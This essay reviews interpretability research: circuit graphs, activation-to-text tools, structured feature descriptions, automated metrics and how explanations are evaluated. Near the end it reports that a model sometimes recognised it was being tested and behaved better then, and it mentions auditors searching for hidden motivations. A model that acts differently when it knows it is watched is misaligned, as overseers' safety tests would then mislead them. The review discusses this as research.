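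However, the user need not be human. A program could prevent harm by halting a model whenever a certain feature fires, even if no person could say what the feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues hold that features must be human-interpretable to be useful to them, but add that "perhaps in the future it will suffice for them to be AI-interpretable". This possibility challenges a human-centred view more seriously than the existence of mechanisms does. If such programs worked, safety could improve without people understanding models any better. People would then have to trust the program, though, and would want to understand it.

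For now, people do much of the work of reading Anthropic's graphs, which often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after automatic pruning. The researchers labelled features by hand, sometimes starting from a language model's suggestion, because they found human labels more reliable. They also grouped features by hand, because none of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. In one example, a smaller model related to Claude has to complete an acronym for the invented National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat the three as one. They also built an interactive interface for following paths through a graph, and they describe managing the "cognitive load" of complex computations as a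 fundamental challenge of interpretability, which is very close to Hohman's concern.

A person can mislabel a feature even when the graph containing it is accurate. Looking only at examples of text, the researchers took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it actually detected a 6 being added to a 9. Under either label, the feature should activate for 36 + 59. Under the wrong label, it should also activate for 32 + 43, but it would not. A person using that label could have an accurate graph of the first problem and still hold a false belief about the second. The researchers could find such mistakes by plotting a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No such plot exists for most language, and they expect mistakes to be worse for features involved in refusing requests.

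Interventions can show that a feature has a certain effect, but someone has to suspect that its label is wrong before they can choose a prompt that would expose the error. A person can therefore misread an accurate graph, which fits Hohman's distinction between an explanation and the interpretation a person builds from it. It is only an inference, though, that he would not call a circuit understood if no one had read it. The Summit paper ends with a hope for more "human-centered tools for artificial intelligence", which is not an objection to studying mechanisms.

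### Translating activations into text

Reading circuits takes a lot of work, and a language model could do some of it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that give one model's activations to a second model and prompt it to describe them in words. One of these methods, the natural language autoencoder, trains the second model with the goal of reconstructing the original activations, so a good description preserves the information in them. Nobody has to supply a correct description in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and others at Anthropic developed the tool, and Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring the internals of models, offers a public version.

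Huang and colleagues report that expert auditors use such tools to look for hidden motivations and for signs that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. The safety argument is about this kind of behaviour, and a plain-language description is far easier to read than a graph with thousands of edges.

A written description is also easier to believe. Huang and colleagues warn that the second model may confabulate descriptions that the first model's computation does not support. Training for reconstruction only partly protects against this, because text that carries information about the activations can still contain false statements or be misunderstood. The data scientists in the Gamut study were eager to rationalise charts, and they may be no more critical of a fluent paragraph. Auditors should therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and test it by intervention, as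 they would a label on a circuit.

Wording also affects how people understand a model. Neuronpedia advertises the tool as a way to "Translate a Model's Internal Thoughts Into Text". Huang and colleagues caution that reports of what a model "believes" or "wants" can lead people to mistake statistical structure for intention, and suggest using the language of algorithms and computation instead.

### Interfaces built on internal representations

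Huang and colleagues open their paper by stating that "Interpretability is fundamentally a human endeavor", and they propose that people should work directly with a model's internal representations, not only with prompts and outputs. They classify interfaces by what a user does (inspect, steer or edit), which part of the model the interface exposes, what that part represents, and what the user wants to achieve. Like Hohman's survey, this classification makes the user's purpose part of the design from the start.

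Only three of the eleven existing tools they classify are for the general public. One of them, TalkTuner, shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their demographic group, and lets them change it. Huang and colleagues report that TalkTuner improved transparency and users' experience. Most of the other tools serve researchers and auditors, who have the time and training to explore features and circuits.

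They also imagine a tool for auditing automated hiring. A reviewer would compare the network's internal pathways for two résumés that differ only in the name of a university. She would then swap the features for the universities and see whether the assessment changed. The swap is essential because a network can represent something about a candidate without using it in the decision. Nobody has tested this design, but it combines a causal test of the network with a question that a particular person needs to answer.

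Huang and colleagues note that members of the public would generally rather know how confident a model is and what context it used than how it works inside. A rejected candidate would probably have little use for a diagram of the circuit, but she would want to know whether her university had counted against her, and whether someone had checked.

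## What makes an explanation good?

A good explanation meets two separate standards, faithfulness and usefulness. It is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and useful if it helps a particular person with a task, such as finding a fault or deciding whether to appeal. For example, a rejected candidate who asks whether her university counted against her needs an answer that is true of the model and that she can act on.

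### The case for each standard

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Nobody needs an explanation from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because the problem is well understood. But a clinical system might aim only to control cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking the medicine. If an explanation lists the information the system uses, a doctor can notice that the patient's habits are missing.

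The example also shows why faithfulness matters. If the explanation wrongly included the patient's habits, the doctor would be reassured that the model had used them, when she should be worried that it hadn't. She could not discover the mistake from the explanation alone.

However, faithfulness does not determine what an explanation should leave out. A complete account of the clinical system would be faithful, but a doctor at a bedside has no time to read it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the explanation people need depends partly on how much time they have, since a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. Usefulness can also be easier to test than faithfulness, because researchers can count how many bad recommendations doctors catch with and without an explanation.

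Such a count covers only the cases in the test. If the explanation is right about those patients and wrong about others, the doctors will do well in the study and badly afterwards. So somebody also has to check faithfulness, especially if doctors will use the system on patients unlike those in the study.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is:

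| Evaluation | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task, or a simpler version of it | Do doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation? |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, doing a simplified task | Can people predict the model's output from the explanation? |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | How few input features does the model use? |

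The last kind needs the fewest resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the measured property helps. For example, counting input features is a reasonable test only if models with fewer features are easier for people to understand. For application-grounded tests, they recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones people have written.

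Hohman classifies the Gamut study as human-grounded, but this may be too modest. The participants were professional data scientists, and making sense of models is part of their job. If that is the application, the study counts as application-grounded under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which includes experts doing a simplified version of their task.

But Hohman's label is safer. The participants were examining other people's models of house prices, wine quality or heart disease. They did not take part as experts in those fields, and no decision depended on their answers. The study also did not measure an outcome such as the number of errors found, which an application-grounded evaluation is meant to do.

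Gamut did not need a separate test of faithfulness because its curves are, in Hohman's words, "effectively the entire model". But a readable explanation of a neural network always omits or approximates something. For example, Summit drops the less important channels, and Anthropic's graphs contain unexplained error nodes. A person can understand such an explanation correctly and still be wrong about the network, so researchers have to check both that the explanation matches the network and that people understand the explanation.

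### What Hohman asked for, and what Apple's later tools measured

In the last chapter of his dissertation, Hohman complains that researchers who build visual tools for machine learning usually study experts' needs beforehand and illustrate the finished tool with example uses, but seldom evaluate whether it succeeded. He also notes, as in his earlier survey, that few machine learning papers include experiments with people.

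Hohman suggests giving tools such as Gamut and Summit to a development team and observing how they are used over a long period, through logs or by studying people at work. He also wants studies with larger datasets, since early research suggested that interpretability and satisfaction fall as scale increases. He writes that interpretability must give people confidence in their next action without misleading them.

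His complaint about evaluation also applies to Summit, because he demonstrated it through exploration scenarios. These scenarios show that a tool can reveal something surprising, but not how often other people would find it or be misled.

Later work at Apple partly met his request. *Symphony* (Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for building interactive displays of data and models from reusable parts. The team, which included Hohman, interviewed nine practitioners, held design sessions with 31 people from 10 teams, and deployed Symphony in three production projects. Practitioners discovered duplicated data and blind spots in their models, and shared their findings with colleagues.

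This is better evidence of usefulness than a satisfaction rating, because anyone can check whether two records are duplicates. But a list of discoveries doesn't show how many problems the teams missed, or whether they would have found the same problems with their old tools.

*Talaria* (2024) presents a tool that shows practitioners how a model runs on a device, including its frame rate, its delay in milliseconds and the power its memory uses, so that they can make it more efficient. An engineer whose model is too slow for a phone can use these figures and verify them by running the model, but the figures do not explain why the model made a prediction. Neither the discoveries made with Symphony nor Talaria's hardware statistics can show whether people's confidence in an explanation is justified, which is the hardest part of what Hohman asked for.

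### Describing a network's features in a structured language

One of Hohman's later projects applies both standards. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, with Hohman as last author, studied how to describe the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. A sparse autoencoder converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

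*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* so that the reconstruction *x̂* is close to *x* while few entries of *f* are above zero. Each entry of *f* is one unnamed feature. If a feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", someone has to work out that it may represent mathematics.

Because a model can have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually use language models to describe them. An explainer model reads passages that activate a feature in the subject model, the network under study, and writes a description. An evaluator model then scores how well the description matches the feature's behaviour. Boggust and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B as subjects and GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and evaluator. They estimate that describing every feature in their GPT-2 set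 would cost about $65.

Descriptions in ordinary English can be wordy and vague, so the researchers made the explainer write in a small formal language. A *symbol* matches exact text, a *lexeme* matches any form of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category, such as colours. Other elements restrict a pattern to a context or combine several patterns. For example, one feature is active on variants of the phrase "expected to", and its description is

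`[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`

The English description of the same feature added that the phrase often indicates a prediction about future events. One participant in the user study relied on this and wrote a sentence that only mentioned the phrase "expected to", thinking it would not activate the feature. The sentence activated the feature strongly.

The researchers compared their language with two existing methods of writing English descriptions. One shows the explainer each token's activation as a number, and the other marks the activating words in the text. The scores (higher is better) below are averages for GPT-2, and the lengths cover all the feature sets.

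| | English, from numbers | English, from marked text | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written from the description activates the feature ("clarity") | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Description picks out activating passages ("detection") | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Description fits the effect of changing the feature ("faithfulness") | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Median length in characters | 55 | 139 | 41 |
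| Same description from a new sample of passages | 12.2% | 0.0% | 33.6% |

Boggust and colleagues are too generous in concluding that their descriptions are as accurate as English ones. Across six measures and three sets of features, English descriptions based on marked text had the higher average in 17 of 18 comparisons. The researchers' statistical tests support rough equality for clarity on all three sets, but for detection and the related measure of responsiveness on only one set each. On GPT-2, the largest gap is in the measure of the feature's effect on the model's output, which is the closest of the six to a causal test.

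Some of the gap may come from the evaluator, which had to learn the new language from a short definition and a few examples, and sometimes misread it. The advantages in length and consistency are clearer. Consistency helps someone reading a circuit, because features that do the same job are easier to spot if their descriptions are identical.

### Testing people against the network

For the user study, Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 AI experts from their organisation and chose 12 features of GPT-2. Each participant read three English descriptions (from marked text) and three semantic regexes, each for a different feature. For each of the six, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The researchers then ran the phrases through GPT-2. A participant's score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its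 activation on the near miss.

Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on nine of the 12 features. They did substantially better with English descriptions on two. One of those two features was active on days of the week within full sentences, but the regex, which was shorter than the English description, mentioned only the days. Many participants therefore wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature.

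This is a good design because it scores people's understanding against the network itself. Someone who found a description clear and satisfying but drew the wrong conclusion from it would get a low score. The Gamut study had no such measure.

The results are only suggestive. About six people saw each description, and the researchers say they wanted qualitative insight and that larger studies could quantify the benefit. They also used only features that they had checked by hand and for which both descriptions had scored above 75% on detection. This is fair for comparing two formats, but it removes the cases in which a description is wrong. The study therefore cannot show whether a neat formal pattern makes people more or less likely to notice a false description. This matters because the Gamut participants so readily trusted what they saw.

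### When automated scores are high for the wrong reason

Automated scoring lets researchers evaluate thousands of descriptions, but a high score may not show that a description captures something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which destroys what a model has learned, and trained sparse autoencoders on both versions of each model. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions.

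In many settings the scores for the trained and random models were similar, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The scores still had some meaning, because they fell to about chance in a control where each word's representation changed at random every time it appeared.

The descriptions of the random models' features may well have been accurate. These features tended to be active on one or a few tokens, and a random network still gives the same word a consistent representation. "Active on the word 'the'" can be a faithful description of such a feature, but it doesn't show anything the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend using random models as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract features are. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models.

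Semantic regexes might supply such a measure. Boggust and colleagues found that descriptions of features in later layers contained more parts and more *fields*, the most abstract element of the language. If descriptions of a random model's features did not change this way, the structure of a description would provide information that its score does not.

### People who check the descriptions

Another response is to bring people back into the process. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for finding out why descriptions of features fail. They used three language models to generate the explanations, and they treated agreement among them as a sign of reliability. A user decides whether a feature is well explained. If it isn't, she decides whether the description missed a pattern in the wording, whether it missed the context, or whether there was nothing to describe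 because the feature is active on unrelated passages ("noisy activation").

Features can also be split badly. One feature in their study seemed to be active on words beginning with "sta", except "state", which had its own feature. Each description was faithful, but the boundary between the two features was arbitrary, and one of the experts noticed this only by comparing them side by side.

Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. Each spent about two hours and labelled 138 to 168 features or pairs by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. They judged only 45% to 51% of the features to be well explained, and attributed most failures to noisy activation. If they are right, the problem is in the features themselves, so better descriptions would not help much.

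Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a rule that used only automated scores, testing both on 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model. The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy, while the experts correctly identified between 67% and 87%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the scores, because the rule used cut-offs designed for choosing which features to inspect.

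Across all five categories, the experts' advantage was much smaller. On macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, the rule scored 0.36 and the individual experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41. The labels the experts had assigned by hand scored at least 0.60, but those the classifier had assigned scored below 0.30. Combining all three experts gave 0.62, but at least one expert had labelled each of the 233 features by hand, so that score is little evidence of accuracy on the thousands of features nobody inspected.

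The order in which people saw the evidence and the explanations also seemed to matter. One expert read the generated explanations before the passages and later had to reverse three judgements. The two who first formed their own hypothesis did not have this problem. Three reversals are few, but Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the evidence first, which is similar to the proposal from the apartment-price experiments.

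### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has proposed a different test. Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger safety goal and can be tested today. Nanda also advises starting with simple methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

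In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda drew on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the result is misleading. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, reports that when researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. This simple method made the test more informative.

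Hohman and Nanda both want evidence that interpretability helps with something, and neither waits for an agreed definition of it before starting work. Nanda's advice to try simple methods first is a reason to compare Gamut with printed curves.

Hohman and Nanda differ over whether a person has to understand anything. Subtracting a pattern from the activations can succeed even if nobody can explain how the model recognises an evaluation, so it could pass Nanda's test without making the model more understandable in Hohman's sense. This may not matter to a team that needs a trustworthy safety evaluation, but it would matter to the doctor with the cholesterol system, who has to decide whether the recommendation suits her patient.

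*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the proposal but objects that it does not explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. For example, the scores that Heap and colleagues studied stayed high for models that had learned nothing. Observing tools in use over a long period, as Hohman proposes, could help. If auditors kept missing faults with a method that did well on its proxy task, researchers would have a reason to change the task.
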